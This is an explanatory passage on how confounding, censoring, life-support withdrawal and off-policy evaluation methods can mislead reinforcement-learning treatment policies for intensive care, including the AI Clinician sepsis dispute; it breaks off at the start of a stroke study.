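Suppose an intensive-care unit has 1,000 patients, half mildly ill and half severely ill. Clinicians give high oxygen flow to 20% of the mildly ill patients and 80% of the severely ill ones. High flow cuts deaths by a fifth in both groups.

| Patients | Deaths with high flow | Deaths with low flow |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 of 100 (4%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
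| Severe | 96 of 400 (24%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

Overall, patients on high flow die twice as often as those on low flow, although high flow helps both severely ill and less severely ill patients. This happens because of confounding by indication, since 80% of the patients on high flow are severely ill, compared with 20% of those on low flow.

A model that includes flow but not severity predicts a 20% risk of death with high flow and 10% with low flow. Both predictions match the records exactly, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Software that chooses the flow with the lower predicted risk would put everyone on low flow, and the model would predict 100 deaths. In fact 175 patients would die, compared with 150 under current care and 140 if everyone received high flow.

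A reward based on observed outcomes has the same problem. With +15 for survival and −15 for death, and no measure of severity in the state, the Q-value is 9 for high flow and 12 for low flow. The learner picks low flow even though its reward is each patient's true outcome. Using observed deaths avoids the errors of a mortality model but does not make the high-flow and low-flow patients comparable. With a predicted-mortality reward, confounding can enter twice, through the risk model and through the Q-function.

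Now take a model that includes severity but not flow. It predicts a risk of 4.8% for mild patients and 25.2% for severe ones, whatever the flow, so changing the flow earns no immediate reward. The change can earn credit only through later measurements, and that credit may be wrong. Suppose the model uses only the latest oxygen saturation, which depends on severity and flow as follows:

| Oxygen saturation | Patients with this reading | Recorded deaths |
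|---|---|---|
| 88% | Severe, low flow | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 95% | Severe, high flow, and mild, low flow | 116 of 800 (14.5%) |
| 99% | Mild, high flow | 4 of 100 (4%) |

Moving a severe patient from low to high flow lowers the predicted risk from 30% to 14.5%, but the true risk falls only to 24%. The model overstates the benefit because half the patients with a reading of 95% were only mildly ill. Adding severity to this model would correct the error, since the flow can be worked out from severity and saturation together. A reward based on predicted risk can also understate a treatment's benefit, because it leaves out any benefit that does not show in the measurements.

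The C-index shows little of this. It is 0.70 for the model with severity alone and rises only to 0.71 when flow is added, even though flow is the only one of the two that clinicians can change.

### Adjusting for severity

The usual remedy is to compare patients of similar severity. In the example, applying each severity group's death rates to all 500 of its patients correctly gives 140 deaths if everyone receives high flow and 175 if everyone receives low flow. Inverse probability weighting reaches the same answer by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their severity. Severe patients had a 20% chance of low flow, so each one who received it counts five times, while each mild patient on low flow counts 1.25 times. The weighted number of deaths with low flow is then 30 × 5 + 20 × 1.25 = 175.

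Both methods need a record of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They also need some patients of every type on each treatment. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can show that the records include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on clinical knowledge. For example, a doctor may raise the oxygen flow because a nurse noticed that the patient looked exhausted, without anyone recording the reason.

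In a sensitivity analysis, researchers calculate how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to change their conclusion. Suppose the records in the example left out severity. The analyst would see only that death was twice as common with high flow. If severe patients die k times as often as mild ones, and make up 80% of the high-flow group and 20% of the low-flow group, confounding multiplies the ratio of death rates by

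(1 + 0.8(k − 1)) / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

With k at 3.5, this factor is 2, which would explain all of the apparent harm. With k at 6, its true value here, the factor is 2.5, and dividing the observed ratio of 2 by 2.5 gives 0.8, the real effect of high flow. In practice the analyst has to guess k and both percentages, and the formula assumes that a single hidden factor raises risk by the same proportion at either flow. They can use the calculation to show that a finding is fragile, but not that the hidden factor exists.

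### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict deaths from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the project's models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. If hospitals had used the model to send patients with asthma home, those patients would have lost the treatment that kept their death rate low.

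The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each characteristic. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same pattern, they could see the weight for asthma and correct it. The neural networks might have contained other dangerous patterns that nobody could find.

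Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.86% of whom died. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared, with an area under the curve of 0.857, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. They suggest deleting such terms from the model or having experts redraw them. Either change removes a misleading estimate, but if few patients with asthma went without intensive care, the records contain little evidence of the risk they would face without it.

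In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers but needed repair before it could guide treatment. An insurer needs to know how many patients will die under usual care, and the asthma pattern is correct for that purpose.

If a model adds up its terms, the weight of a fixed characteristic such as asthma cancels out of a reward based on changes in log-odds, so it may do little harm. Features that change during a stay still affect the reward. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea test, probably because doctors rarely order the test for patients who look healthy. If software could choose which tests to order, a reward based on such a model would encourage it to stop ordering this one. Riachi and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which software avoids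 blood tests that might lower its reward by showing a worsening infection.

### The sickest sepsis patients

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* trained a policy on 17,898 patients. The reward was +15 for surviving intensive care and −15 for death, with smaller penalties during treatment for rising SOFA scores and blood lactate. Among patients with SOFA scores above 15, the policy's choices differed from physicians'. According to Riachi and colleagues, it recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients. The original paper attributes the difference to the small number of such cases and cautions against using the policy for them. Patients in this group whose doses matched the policy's recommendations did not have the best survival.

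The SOFA penalties cannot fully explain this tendency, because Gottesman and colleagues also saw it with a reward based only on survival. They traced it to the lack of untreated patients among the sickest.

Adjusting for severity does not solve this problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* already included the SOFA score in the state, but its data had too few comparable patients who had received less treatment. In the oxygen example, suppose all 500 severe patients received high flow and 24% died. The only patients on low flow would be mild ones, with a 5% death rate. Software that applied that rate to severe patients would recommend low flow for them, although 30% of them would die on it. More records from the same hospitals would not help if clinicians there never gave severe patients low flow. A few exceptions might not help much either, since a very sick patient who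 goes untreated may have refused treatment or may be healthier than the score suggests.

### When treatment changes severity

Adjustment is harder when treatments are given in sequence. Suppose high flow in the morning raises a patient's oxygen saturation by noon, and clinicians use the noon reading to set the afternoon flow. An analyst must adjust for the noon reading to compare the afternoon treatments fairly, but doing so in an ordinary regression removes any benefit that came through better saturation from the morning treatment's estimated effect.

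Statisticians have developed methods for this situation. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend using them to build models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment strategy. They name three:

- G-computation models how patients change after each treatment, then uses those models to work out what would happen if everyone followed the strategy.
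- Inverse probability weighting gives more weight to patients whose sequence of treatments was unlikely given their condition at each step.
- A marginal structural model relates the outcome to the treatment history, usually in data weighted in this way. Later measurements affect the weights but do not enter the outcome model as predictors, so the benefit of earlier treatment is not removed.

All three can estimate survival over time, but they require records that contain every confounder at every step. Some patients in a similar condition must also have received each treatment in the strategy, and the models of treatment or outcome must be accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues say that data from randomised trials are ideal for this purpose, and that the assumption of no unmeasured confounders may not hold in ordinary records.

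Q-learning also accounts for how treatment changes a patient's later condition, but its values can be read as treatment effects only under similar assumptions. Gottesman and colleagues note that confounders are hard to identify even for a single decision and harder for a sequence. Riachi and colleagues cite experiments by Oberst and Sontag in which hidden confounders led a learned model to wrongly predict that patients would be discharged under a new policy.

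### How an accurate model can cause harm

Even an accurate mortality model can cause harm when clinicians use it to decide who gets treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. More of them then die early, as the model predicted, so it appears to work well.

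The oxygen example shows how the C-index can mislead in both directions. In each row, the same model ranks severely ill patients as higher risk, and the hospital uses it to decide who gets high-flow oxygen.

| Change in treatment | Deaths per 1,000 patients | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone received high flow, and now only mild patients do | 140 before, 170 after | 0.71 before, 0.73 after |
| Nobody received high flow, and now only severe patients do | 175 before, 145 after | 0.72 before, 0.69 after |

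The first change withholds high flow from severe patients, which causes 30 more deaths and raises the C-index by widening the gap in risk between the two groups. The second prevents 30 deaths and lowers the C-index by narrowing that gap. A hospital that judged the model by its C-index would keep the harmful rule and might abandon the helpful one.

Checking calibration would show that something had changed. After the first change, the model would still predict a 24% risk for severe patients, but 30% would die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has not affected outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes did not depend on the change.

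The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that clinicians previously treated everyone or no one. Intensive care is more complicated, so the proofs show that such harm is possible but not how often it happens. The same pattern appeared in numerical experiments where the treatment helped some patients and harmed others.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a model trained on the new records predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. A treatment policy trained on those records would have no cases showing whether ECMO might have helped. Balcarcel and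 colleagues recommend testing prediction models in trials that randomly assign hospitals, units or teams to use the model or not.

### Deaths after withdrawal of life support

Death in intensive care is a less objective outcome than it seems, because it often depends on a decision to withhold or withdraw life support. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients*, a study of bloodstream infections, reports that such decisions precede most deaths in intensive care. In *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, Giabicani, Le Terrier and colleagues (2023) studied 4,671 patients in 163 units. The share of patients whose life support was limited varied nearly sixfold between centres, and 95% of those whose life support was withdrawn died in the unit.

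Clinicians were more likely to limit treatment for older and frailer patients, so a model trained on these deaths partly predicts clinicians' decisions to limit treatment. It is hard to foresee which way this will bias a treatment policy. Stopping vasopressors shortly before a death may look like the cause, but if clinicians withdraw support after days of aggressive treatment, that treatment may look harmful instead.

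Some of these patients might have recovered. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after their hearts had been restarted. They asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths that followed withdrawal of life support, organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. The median estimate was below 1%, but in 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or higher, and in 16% all of them did. Nobody can check these estimates, because the patients died.

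Excluding patients who had life support withdrawn is not a good solution. Elmer and colleagues point out that the remaining patients may no longer be representative, and that nobody knows in advance which new patients will have it withdrawn. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would leave less data to learn from.

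### Discharge and the length of follow-up

Treating discharge as ordinary censoring can cause a large error. *Informative Censoring* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 441 COVID-19 patients in New York, of whom 24.0% died within 30 days. With discharged patients treated as lost to follow-up, the standard method estimated 30-day mortality at 43.1%. That method divides each day's deaths by the number of patients still in hospital, so if 80 of 100 patients have gone home by day 30, one death that day counts as one in 20 instead of one in 100.

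The error also led to underestimates of the difference in hazard between age groups. Treating discharge as censoring in a Cox model gave patients over 65 about 3.2 times the hazard of those under 45, whereas three corrected analyses gave ratios between 5.4 and 5.9. Younger patients tended to leave earlier, so the patients who remained were increasingly old and sick.

There are several ways to correct for this, each with its own assumption:

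- Researchers can assume that discharged patients were still alive at day 30, which gave Lin and colleagues an estimate of 24.6%. *Adiposity and mortality among intensive care patients*, a British study, made the same assumption but noted that it becomes less plausible over longer periods. It is also doubtful for patients sent to a hospice.
- They can give extra weight to patients who remain in hospital and resemble those who left. This gave 22.8%, and it requires the records to explain who leaves and when.
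- They can treat discharge as a competing event that rules out a death in hospital, as Resche-Rigon, Azoulay and Chevret (2005) did in *Evaluating mortality in intensive care units*. This needs no assumption about what happens after discharge, but it estimates only deaths in hospital.

The follow-up period also affects what a policy learns. Resche-Rigon and colleagues studied 203 cancer patients on ventilators, of whom 35.5% had died in hospital by day 14 and 47.8% by day 60. About a quarter of these deaths came after day 14, so a 14-day endpoint would have counted those patients as survivors. A seven-day endpoint excludes many later events unrelated to treatment, but it would also give the full reward for survival to a treatment that only delays death from day 6 to day 10.

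In-hospital death depends on when and where hospitals discharge patients, and a transfer to a hospice counts as survival. Ninety-day death avoids this if researchers can trace patients after discharge, but it includes more deaths that have little to do with intensive care. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, chose in-hospital death because unrecorded factors could affect survival over three months. About 13% of their patients died in hospital, whereas Gottesman and colleagues reported that 21% of a similar group from the same database died within 90 days.

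Another error, called immortal time bias, occurs when patients have to survive for a certain time before they can count as treated. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die in the first two days. On day 3, clinicians give a useless drug to 40 of the 80 survivors, and 10 patients in each half later die, so 25% of the treated patients die. If the analyst counts everyone else as untreated, 30 of those 60 patients die, or 50%, and the drug appears to halve mortality. Starting the comparison on day 3 gives 25% in both groups. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this error when it compares actions among patients who are alive at the same step, but the error can return if researchers classify patients by their treatment over a whole stay.

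### Survival with severe disability

Most outcome rewards also treat all survivors alike. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 94 of the 714 patients who left hospital alive were still unresponsive. A reward of +15 for survival would give those 94 the same score as patients who recovered fully, so a policy could improve its score by keeping more people alive without restoring consciousness.

Designers can give different rewards for different levels of recovery, but then they have to decide how much each level is worth and when to measure recovery. Elmer and colleagues counted being conscious but dependent on others at discharge as a good outcome, because most patients continue to improve in the months after a cardiac arrest.

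## Scoring a policy without treating anyone

Trying a newly trained policy on patients could harm them, so researchers first use the records of patients treated by clinicians to estimate the policy's value and whether it would do better than the clinicians did. Every method of this off-policy evaluation relies on the previous section's assumptions that the records contain every confounder and that some similar patients received the treatments the policy would choose. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) considers the first assumption likely to be false for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, because clinicians probably used information that the database lacks.

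### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each recorded patient a weight. Patients count for more if the policy would have been more likely than clinicians to choose the treatments they received. Gottesman and colleagues describe the calculation:

1. At each time step, divide the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that clinicians would choose it.
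2. Multiply these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight.
3. Multiply each patient's return by the weight, add up the results and divide by the number of patients.

In an invented example, three patients each face two decisions between low and high oxygen flow. The policy chooses low flow 90% of the time, while the clinicians' probability of choosing it varies with the patient's condition. Survival earns a reward of +100 and death −100, without discounting.

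| Patient | Flow at both steps | Clinicians' probability per step | Policy's probability per step | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 80% | 10% | (0.1/0.8)² = 0.016 | −100 |
| B | Low | 90% | 90% | (0.9/0.9)² = 1 | +100 |
| C | Low | 10% | 90% | (0.9/0.1)² = 81 | +100 |

The estimate is (−1.6 + 100 + 8,100) / 3, or about 2,733, although no policy can score above 100. If C had died, the estimate would have been about −2,667.

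C has a large weight because clinicians rarely give such patients low flow, while the policy nearly always would. C therefore has to represent many similar patients. With enough patients, the method gives the right answer on average, but in a small sample the result depends on the outcomes of a few patients like C. Longer stays make this worse, since a third step of the same kind would raise C's weight to 729. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, such estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

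The clinicians' probabilities are estimates. If the true chance of low flow for C was 20% per step instead of 10%, the weight should be about 20 instead of 81. Confounding is a separate problem. The doctor may have chosen low flow because C looked better than the measurements suggested.

### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. In the example this gives 8,198 / 82.02, or 99.96, which is within the range of possible scores. But the score depends almost entirely on C's outcome, and would have been −97.6 if C had died. The method introduces some bias but reduces variation, and the bias shrinks as the number of patients grows.

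Effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Three equal weights give 3. The weights in the example give 82.02² / 6,562, or 1.03.

The problem is worst for a policy that always recommends the same action in a given state, because one mismatch with the clinicians' actions reduces a patient's weight to zero. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under their learned policy. With 25 patients and a death rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose clinicians'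 most common action matched only 167 patients from start to finish.

This explains why, under one form of weighted importance sampling in the same study, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who counted towards that policy's score were those who had received neither, and they were less sick to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the weights, and evaluating policies that allow several actions in each state so that more patients contribute to the estimate. In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe use effective sample size to check the scores of ventilator policies. These scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from clinical practice. A large effective sample size makes a score less noisy but does not correct for confounding.

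### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by estimating the Q-function of the policy under test. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that it uses the value of the action the policy would choose in the next state instead of the highest estimated value there. In the first section's oxygen example, the best action at step 2 was worth 12, which gave a target of 11.88 for step 1. If the policy being evaluated would choose a different flow, worth 11, the target becomes 10.89. After enough rounds, the policy's score is the Q-value at the start of each stay, averaged across stays.

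The method uses every recorded step and usually gives steadier results than importance sampling. It assumes that the regression model can represent the true Q-function, and it needs data on the actions the policy would choose. Where those data are missing, the regression still produces an estimate, which is used in the next round as if it came from patients. You can't tell from the final score how much it depends on such estimates.

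Some researchers skip this step and read the score directly from the Q-function that trained the policy, which contains the overestimates that training selected. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, compared the two approaches in about 450 training runs. The direct readings were 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted Q-evaluation scores. Rhee also cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens, in which policy rankings from fitted Q-evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true rankings, compared with below 0.3 for direct readings.

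Fitted Q-evaluation can still miss a dangerous policy. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) is about policies that copy clinicians' withdrawal of treatment from dying patients. Nearly all patients in the records whose treatment is withdrawn die, and few comparable patients continue treatment, so the records contain little evidence that stopping was worse than continuing.

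### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, each patient contributes

V̂(s) + w × (R − Q̂(s, a))

Here V̂(s) is the predicted value of following the policy, Q̂(s, a) is the predicted value of the treatment the patient received, R is the actual return and w is the weight. For a longer stay, the estimator applies the same correction at each step, from the last to the first.

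Suppose the model predicts 60 under the policy and 50 under the treatment given, and the weight is 3. The contribution is 60 + 3 × (100 − 50) = 210 if the patient survives and −390 if the patient dies. Over many patients these extreme values tend to cancel, but in a small sample the average can fall outside the possible range.

With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the Q-function or the clinicians' probabilities are correct. This helps when errors in the two are unrelated. An unrecorded sign of severity makes both wrong, which removes this protection in the case that matters most in intensive care.

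Large weights make the correction noisy, and a poor model can leave the estimate biased. In Gottesman and colleagues' results, for example, a weighted doubly robust estimator put the learned policy above clinicians with a fairly narrow spread, but an estimator that used only weights had a wider spread and showed no advantage. The model behind the doubly robust estimate gave the learned policy a very optimistic value of about 70, which would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall below six time steps.

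### When the estimators disagree

Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, scored one sepsis policy in three ways on the same test patients:

| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

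All three methods give the learned policy a higher value, but the clinicians' column is more informative. The value of the clinicians' policy is the average return of the patients they treated, so calculating it doesn't require an elaborate estimator. Yet two of the estimates are about twice the third, so either the methods used different scales or at least one of them is badly wrong. The estimates differ by about 9 points, much more than the estimated benefit of 0.30 to 0.66.

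*Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous fluids for sepsis with never giving them, using a SOFA-based score in which lower is better, and the conclusion depended on the estimator. One estimator gave 66.3 for always giving fluids and 67.2 for never giving them, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Another, designed for records in which some actions are hidden, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. It is not possible to tell from the records alone which estimator is right.

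*Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (Luo et al., 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' apparent performance varied greatly with the evaluation metric and how the researchers defined the decision process. Under some combinations of evaluation method and reward, random policies scored higher than trained ones.

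### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy in this field is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Many later sepsis studies copied its design. It used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, each covering up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 variables per step. A clustering algorithm sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. The policy chose among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99.

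Komorowski and colleagues used 80% of the admissions to count how often each action in each state led to each of the other states. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration, which calculates the value of the current policy, switches to better actions where it finds them, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

They built 500 versions from different samples and clusterings, and scored each one on the remaining patients with weighted importance sampling. They resampled those patients to calculate a lower 95% confidence bound for each score, then selected the version with the highest bound. This favours policies with reliably good scores over those with high but uncertain ones, but it does not correct for choosing among 500 versions. If a lower bound is too high 5% of the time, about 25 of the 500 policies will have bounds above their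 true values, and choosing the highest bound tends to select one of these policies. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* attributes overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations in earlier work partly to the lack of a standard procedure.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the selected policy on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 hospitals, so its score could not benefit from having been selected on the same patients. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for clinicians. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians gave them 17% of the time.

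The size of the estimated benefit is a reason for doubt. With a discount factor of 0.99 and stays of about 14 steps, survival is worth roughly 87 points. The clinicians' score of 56.9 therefore corresponds to about 17% mortality, close to the recorded hospital mortality of 16.4%. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%. Even without discounting, 84.5 would mean about 8% mortality, so changing the doses of two treatments would have roughly halved the recorded death rate.

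Another calculation suggests that the score depended mostly on few patients. To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues treated the policy as choosing its recommended action 99% of the time and the others a combined 1% of the time. If 24 other actions share that 1% equally, each has a probability of about 0.0004. Each time a clinician's action differs from the recommended one, the policy's part of that patient's weight therefore shrinks by a factor of about 2,400. Every patient stays in the calculation, but those whose treatment matches the policy at nearly every step still dominate it.

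The advantage also depended on how Komorowski and colleagues modelled the clinicians. They estimated the clinicians' policy in 500 ways while keeping the AI Clinician's recommendations fixed. The AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of these cases.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the original paper's charts showed a policy of giving no drugs scoring higher than clinicians in most of the 500 versions. They argued that importance sampling gives more weight to stable patients who need little treatment, and almost none to difficult cases in which the policy departs from what clinicians did. If a policy disagreed with clinicians about the sickest patients, those patients' deaths could therefore have little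 effect on its score.

Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug policy's score came from the healthiest patients and called the comparison with clinicians invalid. But they denied that the AI Clinician's score came from the same patients. If it had, they argued, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians give.

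This reply is only partly convincing. Policy iteration produced the recommendations, and weighted importance sampling was used later to score the 500 versions and choose among them. A policy can therefore recommend vasopressors often and still score highly because of the unusual patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations. Jeter and colleagues' suggestion that the software learned to avoid difficult cases is also too strong, since the estimator did not train it. But choosing the best of 500 scores would favour a version that had avoided them by chance.

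Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had received both treatments. About 40% of them died. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equated with 30% mortality. Yet for one patient it recommended no treatment through several hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They blamed the 90-day reward, which does not account for blood pressure. They also blamed the original study's four-hour steps, which can hide a fall in pressure and the treatment that corrected it.

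Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a small and unrepresentative part of their data, and that one patient proves little. They added that the clinicians had also tolerated very low pressure in this patient for more than ten hours, which suggests some unrecorded reason. They defended the 90-day reward with trials in which treatments that improved short-term measurements led to worse survival. They accepted that four hours was coarse.

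As evidence that their model of patients was sound, they simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy and found a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a useful check for programming errors, but the model's transition rates came from the same records, and the comparison doesn't test what would happen under doses different from those the clinicians gave. They also reported that more than 5% of clinicians' decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer did.

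Both sides agreed that the system should not yet be used to treat anyone. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, proposed checking a policy by examining individual patients rather than one overall score. They looked for patients for whom a sepsis model recommended surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicted a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compared each patient's simulated stay with the real one. This revealed a bias towards discharge, and recommendations of high vasopressor doses that may have come from small samples. The model also predicted that some patients would be discharged while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible but would have counted as a success in an average score.

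### Why deaths are lowest when the doses match

Many papers support a policy by plotting mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose the policy recommended. Liu and colleagues describe an early example for sepsis, and the AI Clinician paper has another. Mortality is lowest where the difference is zero and rises on both sides, forming a U. It looks as if patients did best when their doctors happened to give the recommended dose.

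A useless policy can produce the same shape. Suppose 800 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 5% die, while 200 severely ill patients receive 0.2 units and 40% die. The policy recommends no vasopressor for the mildly ill patients. For each severely ill patient, it recommends either 0 or 0.4 units at random, with equal probability.

| Dose given minus dose recommended | Patients | Deaths |
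|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 100 severe | 40 (40%) |
| 0 | 800 mild | 40 (5%) |
| +0.2 | 100 severe | 40 (40%) |

The chart is a perfect U even though the recommendations for severe patients are random. The policy can easily agree with clinicians on patients who need no treatment, and those patients rarely die.

More than nine-tenths of the AI Clinician's agreement with doctors on vasopressors was agreement to give none. The dose given was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time. Patients received the drug 17% of the time and the policy recommended it 30% of the time, so at least 53% of the time none was given and none was recommended.

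Averaging over a stay adds a further distortion. The AI Clinician's chart used each patient's average difference between the doses given and recommended, so doses that were too high and too low could cancel out. A patient who received 0.2 units at each of four steps, when the policy recommended 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.4, has an average difference of zero even though no dose matched. Shorter records also tend to produce more extreme averages. If a coin flip sets each recommendation to 0 or 0.4, a patient who received 0.2 units at a single recorded step must have a difference of +0.2 or −0.2, whereas an average over 16 such steps falls within 0.05 of zero about 79% of the time. If patients who die early leave shorter records, their deaths will be concentrated at the edges of the chart even when everyone was equally ill at the start.

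Gottesman and colleagues drew the chart for their learned policy, for random treatment and for no treatment. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable, partly because of how the researchers had grouped the doses. A few patients received very large doses, so the typical dose in every group except the highest was close to zero on the chart's scale, and almost any policy looked like no treatment. The researchers advise against using such charts. A paper that includes one should at least show the same chart for a policy known to be useless.

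### Scores measured in predicted risk

When an off-policy estimator's reward comes from a mortality model, even a perfect estimator will reproduce the model's errors. With the oxygen-saturation model from the previous section, it would estimate that moving 100 severe patients to high flow prevents 15.5 deaths, when the true number is 6. More records would not correct this error, and neither would randomly assigning the flow if the trial measured success by the same model.

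When researchers train and evaluate a policy with the same reward, they can miss that it has learned to exploit the reward model's errors, because those errors also raise its score. Peng and colleagues' scores, for example, measure how much their sepsis policies were expected to lower the risk predicted by their own network, not how many lives the policies would save.

*ClinSDT* (2026) is further removed from observed outcomes. It simulates patients for five or ten steps and scores each policy by the predicted change in SAPS-II, a measure of illness severity. On MIMIC-III, its own policy scored +8.75 after ten steps, compared with +2.94 for the best competitor. But each policy had its own forecasting model, and the paper acknowledges that the scores are not on a shared independent scale. The gap could therefore come from a more optimistic forecasting model rather than a better policy.

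Scoring all policies on observed deaths avoids errors of this kind, whatever reward they were trained on. But observed deaths are a noisy measure, which is why researchers started using predicted risk.

### Moving a policy to another setting

The AI Clinician scored well on data from 128 hospitals, as it had on the Boston data. This second test did not check whether the scoring method was accurate, because the same estimator can be wrong in the same direction wherever doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively. It also measured in-hospital death instead of 90-day death, because the second database did not record deaths after discharge.

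Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, including Komorowski, examined a larger move, from intensive care to the emergency department, in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (2025). Important decisions about sepsis are made in the emergency department, and the researchers asked whether the data available there were adequate for the AI Clinician. The policy needs enough measurements to place a patient in one of its 750 states, and a newly arrived patient may have few test results. Filling the gaps with typical values could put a very sick patient in a state meant for healthier ones. The original study already had a milder form of this problem, because its software used some laboratory results before doctors would have had them.

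*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* tested policies on MIMIC-IV without retraining them. In one audit, where lower sensitivity is better, a policy called MedDT scored 0.10 and the paper's preferred policy scored 0.01. The gap was wider than on the original data, which the paper attributes to MedDT's reliance on correlations with past treatment. Such an audit can expose a policy that has learned the wrong pattern, but it cannot show that patients would live longer under the other policy.

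### The stroke study

Rhee investigated how an apparent improvement can disappear when the reward changes. The study used data from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals to evaluate the choice of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. This is not an intensive-care decision, but the methods were the same. The policy chose among six drug strategies at two points, during acute treatment and at discharge. The reward was based mainly on patients' scores three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

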